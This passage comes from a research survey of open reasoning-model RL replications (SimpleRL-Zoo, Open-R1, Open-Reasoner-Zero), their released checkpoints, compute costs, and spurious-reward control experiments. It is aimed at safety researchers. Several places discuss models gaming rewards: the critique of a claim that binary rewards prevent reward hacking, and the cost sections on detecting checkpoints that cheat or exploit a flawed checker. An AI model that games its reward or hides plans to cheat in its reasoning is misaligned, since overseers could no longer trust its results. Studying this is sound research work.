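| Mistral Small 24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Medium | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 |
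| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hard | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Hard | 45.9 | 61.9 |

The project in the 0.5B row and TinyZero started from the same Qwen base model. The model failed at Countdown in TinyZero but improved at school maths in the other project, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. A model this small may hit a Countdown target too rarely to earn much more than the 0.1 reward for format.

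These averages have some weaknesses. About two thirds of Mistral 7B's total gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 21.2 to 75.0, and GSM8K problems made up much of its training set. The averages also use a single attempt at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a maths competition. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 40.0 on that attempt but 24.0 when the group averaged 32 attempts.

The "before" scores are uncertain too. On the 500-problem MATH test, the group gave the untrained Qwen2.5-Math 7B a score of 52.4 in the blog post and 63.6 in the paper. The trained versions scored 77.2 and 80.2. Reinforcement learning therefore appears to have added about 25 points in the blog post and 17 in the paper, and most of that difference comes from how the group tested the same untrained model. Base models are very sensitive to prompt wording, so safety researchers who use one as their "before" model are likely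 to have the same problem.

#### Longer answers and better reasoning

Answers got longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math 7B's answers grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 steps. Many people had taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to think, so Zeng and colleagues checked what the extra tokens contained.

They first separated answers that ended naturally from those that hit the length limit. For most models, fewer than 5% hit the limit, and the answers that ended naturally got steadily longer. Mistral 7B hit the limit far more often, and when the group read its responses, they found gibberish in a mixture of languages. Its average response length and accuracy had both risen like the other models', so the problem would not have been visible in either curve.

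They then had GPT-4o look for four habits in answers to olympiad problems: backtracking after an error, verifying a result, setting subgoals and working through cases. The models changed in quite different ways:

- In Mistral Small 24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%.
- Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B verified results and worked through cases three to four times as often as before.
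- The two smallest Qwen models mainly learned to set subgoals, which became four to five times as common.
- Qwen2.5 7B and 32B had most of these habits before training and changed little, though their answers still got longer.
- Mistral 7B rarely showed any of the habits, before or after.

This is good evidence that length and reasoning habits do not always change together. An "aha moment" in a Qwen run may also be a habit that the base model already had. Zeng and colleagues attribute such habits to the large amount of synthetic data in Qwen's pretraining. This is one of several reasons to doubt that results from Qwen models apply generally.

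The exact percentages are less reliable. GPT-4o's prompt included an instruction to "actively identify and emphasize" helpful habits, which could lead it to find too many. This would matter less if it inflated every checkpoint equally, but longer answers give GPT-4o more text in which to find these habits. Counting words such as "wait" and "recheck" instead seems to be worse. In DeepSeek-Math 7B, those words stayed rare throughout training, while GPT-4o's labels showed a clear rise in the habits. The group read a number of the labelled answers and found real checking in them without any of the keywords.

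Zeng and colleagues also tested whether training had taught Mistral Small 24B anything new or had only made its existing good answers more common. If training had only made them more common, the base model should match the trained one when given enough attempts per problem. It was still behind at 128 attempts, and the gap stayed between 13 and 30 points. This result is only suggestive, because it covers one model and about 70 competition problems.

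#### Settings that changed the outcome

In one of its side experiments, the group subtracted a point whenever the final answer was not in a LaTeX box. Llama 3.1 8B, which often left out the box at first, wrote longer and longer answers without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed. Qwen2.5 7B could follow the format from the start, but it also did worse later in training.

When trained on the hard set, Mistral 7B earned too little reward to learn from, and its answers got longer but no more accurate. Qwen2.5 7B wrote shorter answers and scored lower when trained on the easy set than on the hard set. With Mistral Small 24B, raising the group size from 8 to 32 answers per problem added about 6 points after 100 steps, while groups of one or four made training unstable.

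In the side experiment most relevant to comparisons with Ai2's models, the group gave Mistral Small 24B different amounts of SFT on a general chat dataset and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The model reached an average of 49.6 with no SFT, 44.6 after 20 SFT steps and 34.4 after 1,000. SFT on short maths solutions had a similar effect and also made verification rarer. The comparison stops at 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so the SFT models might have caught up later. Ai2's Think models also learned from long reasoning traces, which could work quite differently. Still, findings from zero RL may not carry over to models that went through SFT first.

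#### What the group released

The project's repository page, Zeng, Huang and colleagues' *simpleRL reason* (2025), links to the code, the training data and the final weights of all ten models. It also promises "some of the intermediate checkpoints". The example commands save the weights every five steps, so a 100-step run would have left about 20 checkpoints on the group's machines.

Those checkpoints are not in the main branches of the two model repositories that are easiest to compare, HKUST NLP Group's *Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo* and *DeepSeek-Math-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo*. Each has only four commits. The Qwen repository holds 30.5 GB of files, about the size of one copy of a 7.6-billion-parameter model at four bytes per weight. Other branches, which `list_repo_refs` would show, could hold more checkpoints, but the page gives no instructions for loading any.

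The page links to no training logs or rollouts either. The paper plots accuracy, length and the four habits for every model. The code includes a viewer for comparing a model's answers at different training steps, but outsiders have to repeat the training to get the checkpoints it needs. They do have ten matched pairs of base and trained models from four families, which are a better test of generality than any number of checkpoints from one Qwen run.

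### Open-R1

Hugging Face, the company behind the model-hosting site, took on the whole pipeline. In an early progress report, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* team identified the missing pieces as the training pipeline and the synthetic data. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the project's README, sets out three steps:

1. Recreate DeepSeek's distilled models by collecting reasoning traces from R1 and training smaller models on them.
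2. Recreate the zero RL run that produced R1-Zero, probably with large new datasets for maths, reasoning and code.
3. Go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages, as DeepSeek did for R1.

In the latest item in the README's news list, dated 26 May 2025, Hugging Face announced that it had completed step 1. It has not announced completing step 2 or step 3. The team at least began step 2, since the sidebar of Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025) collection includes another collection called "Open R1-Zero Math", and the repository has working GRPO code with several example recipes.

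The project looks dormant, though its README still describes it as a work in progress. Two websites that track GitHub activity took snapshots about a year after the project started. SourcePulse's *open-r1* page shows no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days, and the last commit five months earlier. ecosyste.ms' *Open R1* page lists the last update as seven months earlier, with 328 issues still open. The snapshots have no exact dates, so we can't tell from them when work stopped.

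#### Datasets and the distilled model

Step 1 produced three main datasets of text generated by R1. OpenR1-Math-220k, from February 2025, has 220,000 traces for maths problems. CodeForces-CoTs followed in March with 100,000 solutions to 10,000 programming problems. Mixture-of-Thoughts, from May, has 350,000 verified traces across maths, code and science.

Hugging Face used the last of these to train OpenR1-Distill-7B. According to the model card, *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, Hugging Face started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a longer context window and ran five passes of SFT with a single seed. It aimed to match DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model, which has public weights but no public data.

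| Benchmark | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Elsewhere in the README, Hugging Face gives DeepSeek's model 50.8 on AIME, 94.5 on MATH-500 and 50.5 on GPQA Diamond, so repeating a test can move a score by one or two points. The two models are about equal on three of the benchmarks, but the gap on MATH-500 is too large to explain this way. "Replicates" is a fair description of overall ability, but it doesn't imply that the two models also refuse, flatter or cheat at the same rates.

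The model card links to a training log on Weights & Biases and to a separate dataset of evaluation logs. It mentions no step checkpoints, although Hugging Face tested the model after each of the five passes. SFT involves no rollouts, so the 350,000 published traces are all the text that this model learned from, and a researcher can search them for examples of any odd habit it shows. Open-R1's record of its training text is therefore more complete than those of the other three projects, but it is the least useful of the four for studying what reinforcement learning does.

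### Open-Reasoner-Zero

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, came closest to Open-R1's second step. It applied zero RL to Qwen2.5 base models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* lists its 18 February release as the first public dataset and code for an R1-style run from a base model. TinyZero's code and Zeng and colleagues' first release had come out in January, so Hu and colleagues' narrower description of theirs as the first *large-scale* one is more accurate.

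Open-Reasoner-Zero's training data contain 129,000 problems, mostly maths. Hu, Zhang and colleagues' repository page, *Open Reasoner Zero* (2025), divides them into an original 57,000, some of them from Tülu 3's maths data, and another 72,000 that come mainly from Open-R1's OpenR1-Math-220k dataset. The two projects are therefore not independent, and a wrong answer in the Open-R1 data could have carried over into Open-Reasoner-Zero's reward.

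Each step used 8,192 answers, 64 for each of 128 problems, the same total as in SimpleRL-Zoo. The 32B model trained for 1,100 steps, roughly one pass over the data. Hu and colleagues then picked out about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 steps. They published this hard set separately, and it serves as a small record of which problems the model was failing during the run.

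The reward is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues argue that such a minimal design leaves no room for reward hacking. That is a plausible reason not to add bonuses for format or style, which a model could learn to exploit. But the general claim is too strong, because a model that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still gets full reward. Hu and colleagues did make lucky guesses less likely by leaving out multiple-choice questions.

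#### PPO and the released critics

Unlike the other large replications, Open-Reasoner-Zero uses PPO, with no KL penalty. The usual name for PPO's second, reward-predicting network is the *critic*. With the settings that Hu and colleagues chose, the advantage of the token at position $t$ reduces to

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction just before the token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 at the start of an answer and 0.9 once the model has found the key idea. If the answer turns out to be correct, the early tokens have an advantage of 0.6 and the later ones only 0.1. If it is wrong, those figures become −0.4 and −0.9, so the strongest push falls on the part where the model threw away a likely success. The team then rescales the advantages across the batch. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

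Hu and colleagues released both the model and its critic at all four sizes. None of the other projects discussed here released critics for their reasoning runs. A researcher can give the critic any text and see where the predicted reward rises or falls. In the published version of their paper, Hu and colleagues used this to show that the critic assigns lower value to repetitive text. The same method could test whether a critic has learned to predict high reward for a shortcut, but only at the end of training, because the listed releases don't include earlier versions of the critics.

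#### A tenth of the training steps

The main claim is that the 32B model beat the model DeepSeek trained with zero RL on the same Qwen 32B base, using a tenth of the training steps. The comparison covers AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, and does not include the much larger R1-Zero. An earlier model card, Hu, Zhang and colleagues' *Open Reasoner Zero 7B* (2025), gave the figure as a thirtieth, but only for GPQA Diamond. The team was still extending the run then.

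Step counts are a poor measure for this claim because the number of answers per step can differ between runs. Over 1,200 steps, the 32B model learned from about 9.8 million answers, four times as many as Ai2's extended 32B Think run. If DeepSeek's run was ten times as long, it would have used the same total with about 820 answers per step, and fewer with smaller batches. The result shows that a simple recipe with large batches works well, but not that it needs only a tenth of the computation.

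#### A jump that outsiders cannot examine

Around step 680 of one run, the reward, the average answer length and the length of correct answers containing reflective phrases all began to rise faster. Hu and colleagues read answers from before and after this point and found more pronounced reflection afterwards. They identified reflective answers by five keywords, a kind of measure that Zeng and colleagues found unreliable, so reading the answers gives better evidence here.

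Safety researchers would want to study a sudden change like this, for example to see whether checking became more common before or after the reward rose. The repository page offers no step checkpoints, public log or rollouts for this. According to the page, users who run the training themselves will see the log in their terminal. A rerun would be especially clean because the team updated the model once per batch of answers, so every answer in a batch came from a single set of weights, unlike in OlmoRL.

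### The releases side by side

None of the four replications documents a downloadable set of intermediate checkpoints, so Olmo 3 is the main source for studies that follow one reinforcement learning run. Like Tülu 3, the replications all start from base models whose pretraining data is not public. For the zero RL projects, the base model serves as the "before" checkpoint. In the table, "none listed" means that the project's main pages mention no such material, and the Open-R1 row covers OpenR1-Distill-7B.

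| Release | Stage checkpoints | Step checkpoints | Logs | Rollouts | Data | Code | Repeat seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | None listed | Curves in paper | None listed | All stages | Yes | Scores for SFT only |
| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, final | Some runs | Linked | None listed | All stages | Yes | None listed |
| TinyZero | None listed | None listed | Linked | None listed | Preparation script | Yes | None listed |
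| SimpleRL-Zoo | Final, ten models | Promised | Curves in paper | None listed | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Open-R1 | Final SFT | None listed | Linked | Not applicable to SFT | 350,000 traces | Yes | One seed |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Final model and critic, four sizes | None listed | Curves in paper | None listed | Yes, with hard subset | Yes | None listed |

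## What it costs to make a run and to study one

Making a run costs far more than studying one whose checkpoints are already public. A project has to pay for training and for storing and evaluating checkpoints, but published cost figures usually cover only the training.

Most of these groups used Nvidia's H100, so the cost is roughly the number of GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) multiplied by the hourly rent. Ettinger and colleagues assumed $2 an hour for Olmo 3. Rents have risen since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. A small group renting by the hour will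 probably pay closer to $3.53, which adds 29% to an estimate made at $2.74.

### Training the 32B Olmo model

The 32B Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs = 1,376,256 GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour

Pretraining in all its phases took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. Nine days of the whole cluster comes to $442,000, counting every GPU Ai2 had reserved, including any that sat idle while a DPO job ran on 64 of them.

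For SFT, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel:

4 runs × 256 GPUs × 36 hours = 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000

Evaluating, merging and checking the results took another 12 hours. A group repeating this stage can use the learning rates that Ai2 settled on, but it still needs two of the four runs because the released model averages the weights of two. Those two runs would cost about $37,000.

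DPO was much cheaper. A full sweep over learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, so a single job used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or $2,300. Reinforcement learning took about five days, and instability wasted at least one of them. After the first release, Ai2 continued its best run to make Olmo 3.1 Think:

21 days × 24 hours × 224 GPUs = 112,896 GPU-hours, or about $226,000

Extending the run by 1,550 steps cost about $146 a step, or 14 cents an answer. At $2.74 an hour, the same extension would cost $309,000.

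The $2.75 million includes crashes and restarts because Ettinger and colleagues calculated the cost from elapsed time. It excludes the Olmo 3.1 extension and most of the research. They developed the recipe on models of 7B or smaller and then applied it quickly to the 32B model, so the total doesn't include ideas that failed at 7B. Larger models cost more. Ai2 (2025) reports training Tülu 3 405B on 256 GPUs, and a day on 256 H100s now costs about $17,000.

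### Cheaper runs

TinyZero's reported cost of under $30 covers one successful run on a toy task. Its script for the 3B Instruct model uses two GPUs, and $30 would now rent both for about five and a half hours. The reported cost excludes failed runs, such as those with the 0.5B model, and any testing beyond the reward.

According to Zeng and colleagues' project page, *simpleRL reason*, training a 7B or 14B model took 16 H100s about 15 hours, and training the 32B model took 64 H100s a day and a half. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $480 for each smaller model and about $4,600 for the 32B. The group trained ten models in all. The six between 7B and 14B, together with the 32B, come to about 3,700 GPU-hours, or $10,300 at today's higher rental prices. That excludes the side experiments and the extensive testing. Zeng and colleagues evaluated the models every five steps, allowing up to 16,000 tokens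 per answer, and paid for GPT-4o to label the reasoning habits.

Zeng and colleagues' 32B run cost about half a cent per answer at $2 an hour. The Olmo 3.1 extension, also 32B, cost 25 times as much per answer. Answer length probably explains most of the difference, since Olmo's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and Zeng and colleagues cut theirs off at 8,192. Anyone budgeting for reinforcement learning should therefore estimate answer length before the number of steps.

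Open-R1 is harder to price. Hugging Face trained OpenR1-Distill-7B on eight GPUs, but the model card doesn't give the hours. The linked training log should, since Weights & Biases normally records how long a run lasted. The cost of that run would still exclude the ten numbered experiments on learning rates, data mixtures and other settings that preceded it, and the generation of the 350,000 reasoning traces. Hugging Face ran DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H100s for data generation, and that setup now costs about $44 an hour.

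Open Thoughts reports that a comparable SFT run, *OpenThinker 7B*, took 20 hours on 32 H100s, or 640 GPU-hours, for three passes over its data. That figure also excludes the resources used to produce the training data.

Training a small model can still take a lot of compute. The *JustRL* project trained two 1.5B models for thousands of steps with one fixed recipe. Training took about 15 days on 32 A800s, an older Nvidia GPU, or 11,520 GPU-hours. The recipe was not tuned for each model, so there was no hyperparameter sweep to add to this total. Zeng and colleagues trained a 7B model in 1/48 of the GPU-hours, partly because the A800 is slower than the hardware they used. The *JustRL* project released the weights and an evaluation script.

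| Run | GPU-hours | At $2 | At $2.74 | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero, 3B | 11 to 15 | Under $30 | $30 to $41 | Failed runs, evaluation |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B or 14B | 240 | $480 | $658 | Side experiments, evaluation, GPT-4o labels |
| OpenThinker 7B (SFT) | 640 | $1,280 | $1,754 | Training data, other runs |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 32B | 2,304 | $4,608 | $6,313 | Side experiments, evaluation, GPT-4o labels |
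| Olmo 3 32B Think, one SFT run | 9,216 | $18,432 | $25,252 | Three other runs, 12 hours of checks |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, extra RL | 112,896 | $225,792 | $309,335 | The first 750 steps |

(The TinyZero row works backwards from $30, assuming rents between $2 and $2.74.)

Safety researchers who want to remove some data and retrain will mostly care about SFT at 7B. Training speed gives a rough estimate of the GPU time this takes. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7B base model at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, the Instruct SFT stage, which totals about 3.4 billion tokens over two passes, would take about 123 GPU-hours. OpenEuroLLM's Think rerun had about 13 times as many steps as its Instruct rerun, so Think SFT would take about 1,600 GPU-hours if the batch sizes were equal.

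Both estimates are probably low, because Ettinger and colleagues measured that speed on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and reasoning traces can be much longer. The same method gives about 6,400 GPU-hours for a 32B Think SFT run, but the actual run took 9,216. Raising the 7B estimates by the same ratio gives about $490 for Instruct SFT and $6,400 for Think SFT, at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

### Storing the checkpoints

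The repository page for Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* lists 14.6 GB of files for one set of about 7.3 billion weights, at two bytes per weight. Fourteen step checkpoints take up about 204 GB. Including the weights from before and after the run brings the total to sixteen checkpoints and 234 GB, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A researcher who tests and deletes one checkpoint at a time needs only about 15 GB of storage.

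Publishers have more to store, but storage space is a weak reason for wide gaps between checkpoints. Hugging Face has roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, according to Ai2 (2026), and has exempted Ai2's traffic from its usual rate limits. Saving the weights at each of the 2,000 steps of the RL-Zero maths run would take 29 TB, about 1.5% of that space, and saving them every ten steps would take 2.9 TB.

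Optimizer state is bulkier because Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. If the trainer stores those and a precise copy of the weights at four bytes each, a 7B checkpoint grows by about 88 GB, and fourteen such checkpoints would take 1.4 TB. Publishing the optimizer state at two or three points would be a sensible compromise, since a researcher who wants to branch from a run usually needs only one starting point.

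### Evaluating the checkpoints

One real trajectory study, a study that measures the same behaviour at several checkpoints of one model's training, tested 16 checkpoints on 76 prompts and allowed 1,024 tokens per answer. The most text this can produce is

16 × 76 × 1,024 = 1,245,184 tokens

The cost depends on how fast a GPU generates text. Zeng and colleagues' 7B run generated about 819,000 answers and trained on them in 240 GPU-hours. If the answers averaged 900 tokens, the run produced 3 million tokens per GPU-hour, or 91 cents per million tokens at $2.74 an hour. Evaluation should be faster on short answers, because it involves no training.

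| 16 checkpoints of a 7B model, 76 prompts | Most tokens written | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of up to 1,024 tokens | 1.25 million | 0.4 | $1 |
| One reasoning trace of up to 32,768 tokens | 39.8 million | 13 | $36 |
| Sixteen such traces per prompt | 638 million | 213 | $582 |
| The same, with a 32B judge reading every trace | 638 million | 303 | $830 |

The cheapest version costs about a dollar, and downloading and loading the sixteen models may well take longer than generating the answers. The larger figures assume that every trace hits the length limit. They would fall to less than a third if traces averaged 10,000 tokens, although GPUs generate tokens more slowly in long answers.

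The cost estimate for the judge assumes an open 32B model running on rented GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32B model at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU. Reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a judge should be able to read at least that fast. At that speed, 638 million tokens take about 90 GPU-hours, or $247. Judging only the final answers would cost far less, but the judge would miss any plan to cheat that appears only in the reasoning.

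The dollar version is also statistically weak. It collects one answer to each of 76 prompts, so if a model misbehaves on half of them, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. That would hide many real changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Rare behaviours are harder to detect, since a checkpoint that cheats in 1% of its answers has a 47% chance of showing no cheating in 76 answers. Sixteen samples per prompt would give 1,216 answers, about twelve of which should show cheating. More samples help less if the behaviour depends on the prompt, because there are still only 76 prompts.

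Running capability benchmarks on a model's checkpoints can cost more than training the model. Hugging Face samples 64 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, four to each of the 500 in MATH-500 and eight to each of the 198 in GPQA Diamond, for a total of 5,504 answers per checkpoint. It takes several samples per problem because a few answers to a small set of problems give noisy scores. If answers average 10,000 tokens, testing sixteen 7B checkpoints costs about $800, compared with $658 to train one of Zeng and colleagues' 7B models. It makes sense to run all the benchmarks on a few checkpoints and a short test of the target behaviour on every checkpoint.

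### What different budgets can buy

A budget of $100 buys about 36 GPU-hours at $2.74 each, enough to find out when a common behaviour appears in an existing 7B run, or to compare refusals after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Searching the published training data, including Ai2's safety pairs, needs no GPU time. A new run on this budget has to be tiny. Two or three TinyZero runs could show whether a 3B model exploits a flawed checker in Countdown, but the result might not carry over to models that people use.

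With $10,000, a researcher could sample sixteen traces for each of about 900 prompts on sixteen 7B checkpoints and score them with a judge, which is enough for most questions about timing. Questions about cause usually need new runs, because no set of checkpoints shows what the model would have done with a different reward. Comparing three reward rules with three random seeds each would take nine runs. At 7B, nine runs like Zeng and colleagues' would cost about $5,900, leaving $4,100 for evaluation. To test whether a dataset caused a behaviour, the researcher could instead retrain the 7B Instruct SFT stage about ten times for $4,900, leaving out a different source each time. The budget would cover only one retraining of the 7B Think SFT stage.

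Studies of existing checkpoints are unlikely to use up $250,000. Zeng and colleagues' 32B run needed 9.6 times as many GPU-hours as their 7B run, and at that ratio even the most expensive version in the table would cost about $5,800 for a 32B model. Repeating Olmo's 32B post-training with one change would take two SFT runs, one DPO job and 750 steps of reinforcement learning. If those steps cost as much as the ones in the extension, the total is about $203,000. The remaining $47,000 would have to cover evaluation and any crashes, with nothing left for a second seed. The same $250,000 would pay for 380 of Zeng and colleagues' 7B runs, so a new 32B run is worth the money only when the question depends on model size or on very long reasoning.

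## Control runs that test whether the reward caused the change

Intermediate checkpoints show when a behaviour changed, but not whether the reward caused the change. Suppose a 7B model refuses 80% of dangerous requests before reinforcement learning on maths problems and 60% afterwards. Rewarding correct answers may have lowered refusals, but the run also taught the model an answer format and reinforced habits it already had, which could have lowered them too. If a second run with rewards unrelated to correctness lowered refusals to 65%, most of the drop would have little to do with rewarding correct answers.

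A control run keeps the model, the prompts and the number of steps the same, but uses a reward that contains no information about the right answer. Researchers have mainly used these runs to study maths scores. In Qwen models the scores often rose anyway, so the reward may not be the cause of a safety trend measured over the same kind of run either.

### Training with false rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, for 300 steps. They changed only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before training.

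| Reward | An answer earns 1 if it... | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | matches the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | matches a majority-vote answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | wins a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | has something inside a LaTeX box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The result also held when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, although the speed of improvement varied. With no rewards, the model didn't change, as the GRPO formula predicts.

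On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, true rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On a 30-problem test, 4.5 points is between one and two problems.

Most of the gains disappeared outside the Qwen family. Two OLMo 2 models, a 7B base model and its SFT version, improved substantially only with true rewards. False rewards helped Llama models little or made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore advised researchers to test new training methods on several model families and compare them with random and format rewards.

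### Possible explanations

Even if most of the randomly rewarded answers were correct, that wouldn't explain the results, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and their effects on training cancel out on average.

#### Bias in the training algorithm

Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clipping rule caused the change. Trainers often make several updates on one batch of answers. With the usual limits, clipping drops a token from an update if the token's probability has already risen by 20% and the update would raise it further, or if it has already fallen by 20% and the update would lower it further.

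Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, compare a token with a probability of 50% to one at 85%. The first has limits of 40% and 60%, and it stays between them when pushed at random. The second has limits of 68% and 102%. Because no probability can exceed 100%, only the lower limit takes effect, so on average the token gets pushed up. The same is true of any token that starts above about 83%, or above about 79% with OlmoRL's looser upper limit. Random rewards can therefore make a model's most likely choices even more likely.

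When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps. But the unclipped runs varied a lot between seeds, and some improved by chance. They left the mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect real improvements in capability.

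A different bias affects answer length. The original GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so every token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours long wrong answers, and found the same flaw in the PPO code of Open-Reasoner-Zero and the first SimpleRL project. Zeng and colleagues avoided it in SimpleRL-Zoo by averaging the loss over all the tokens in a group, and OlmoRL does the same.

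A random-reward control would probably miss the length bias, because short answers would get larger updates whether they were rewarded or penalized. Researchers studying how a model's reasoning changes with length should also check the loss function.

#### Habits in the base model

Clipping can only amplify something the model already does. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, even though it couldn't run code and had to invent the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with Python to 95.6%. True rewards also raised that share at first, but it fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

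Shao and colleagues then made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, and its score rose 15 points to 64.4. When they withheld the format reward from any answer containing Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. The incorrect reward still raised MATH-500 scores just as much under the same restriction, so Python can't be the whole explanation.

By contrast, the SFT version of OLMo 2 was less accurate when it wrote Python, so amplifying that habit would not have helped. It wrote Python in 98% of its answers and got 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the rest.

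#### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues think Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
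| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly. This is strong evidence of contamination, especially since its recall dropped to zero on the newer tests.

It is less clear whether contamination caused the gains from false rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each. True rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

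But this experiment changed more than whether the model had seen the problems. Long arithmetic expressions are different from the word problems in MATH-500, and the model was less sure of its answers to them. The true reward also differed in giving partial credit for near misses, so an answer of 8,600 would have earned about 0.5 when the correct answer was 8,586. The result fits contamination, but it could also mean that, on the new problems, the model had few response patterns it strongly favored for clipping to amplify.

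#### Model strength

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. It argues against the clipping explanation on the grounds that the bias is too small to matter and that some non-Qwen models also gain. On contamination, it notes that none of its training datasets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't settle whether Qwen had seen the *test* problems, and the paper mentions that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination from MATH.

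*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations may also be partly compatible, because memorised answers and habitual Python code are both high-probability outputs, and clipping could amplify either one.

### How the prompt changes the starting score

Part of the apparent gain comes from testing the untrained model badly. Researchers usually wrap each question in a template, a fixed text that tells the model how to respond. Liu and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several:

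| Prompt | MATH-500 | Average of five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples first | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's maths template | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 0.0 | 0.0 |

They suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why it works best when the answer follows the question immediately. If so, the "base" model has already had something like supervised fine-tuning. This could also help explain why Qwen models reflect on their work before any reinforcement learning, as Zeng and colleagues noticed.

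These scores help explain the random-reward result. Training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4 to 70.8, about what the untrained model scores with no template. With true rewards, it reached 78.5, so only true rewards clearly beat the best prompt. In a follow-up post by the same group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

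Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised Shao's paper and several others for reporting starting scores that differed from official or standardised results. They argued that a real improvement in reasoning should at least beat the score the untrained model gets when shown a few examples. On MATH-500, the model trained with random rewards scored above the 61.6 that the untrained model got with four examples, but barely above what the untrained model got with the question alone.

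Training can also hide the effect of a bad template. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B version of the model with three templates, which gave it very different starting scores. With suitable training problems, all three runs ended at an average of about 40%. Much of the improvement in the run with the lowest starting score was the model recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

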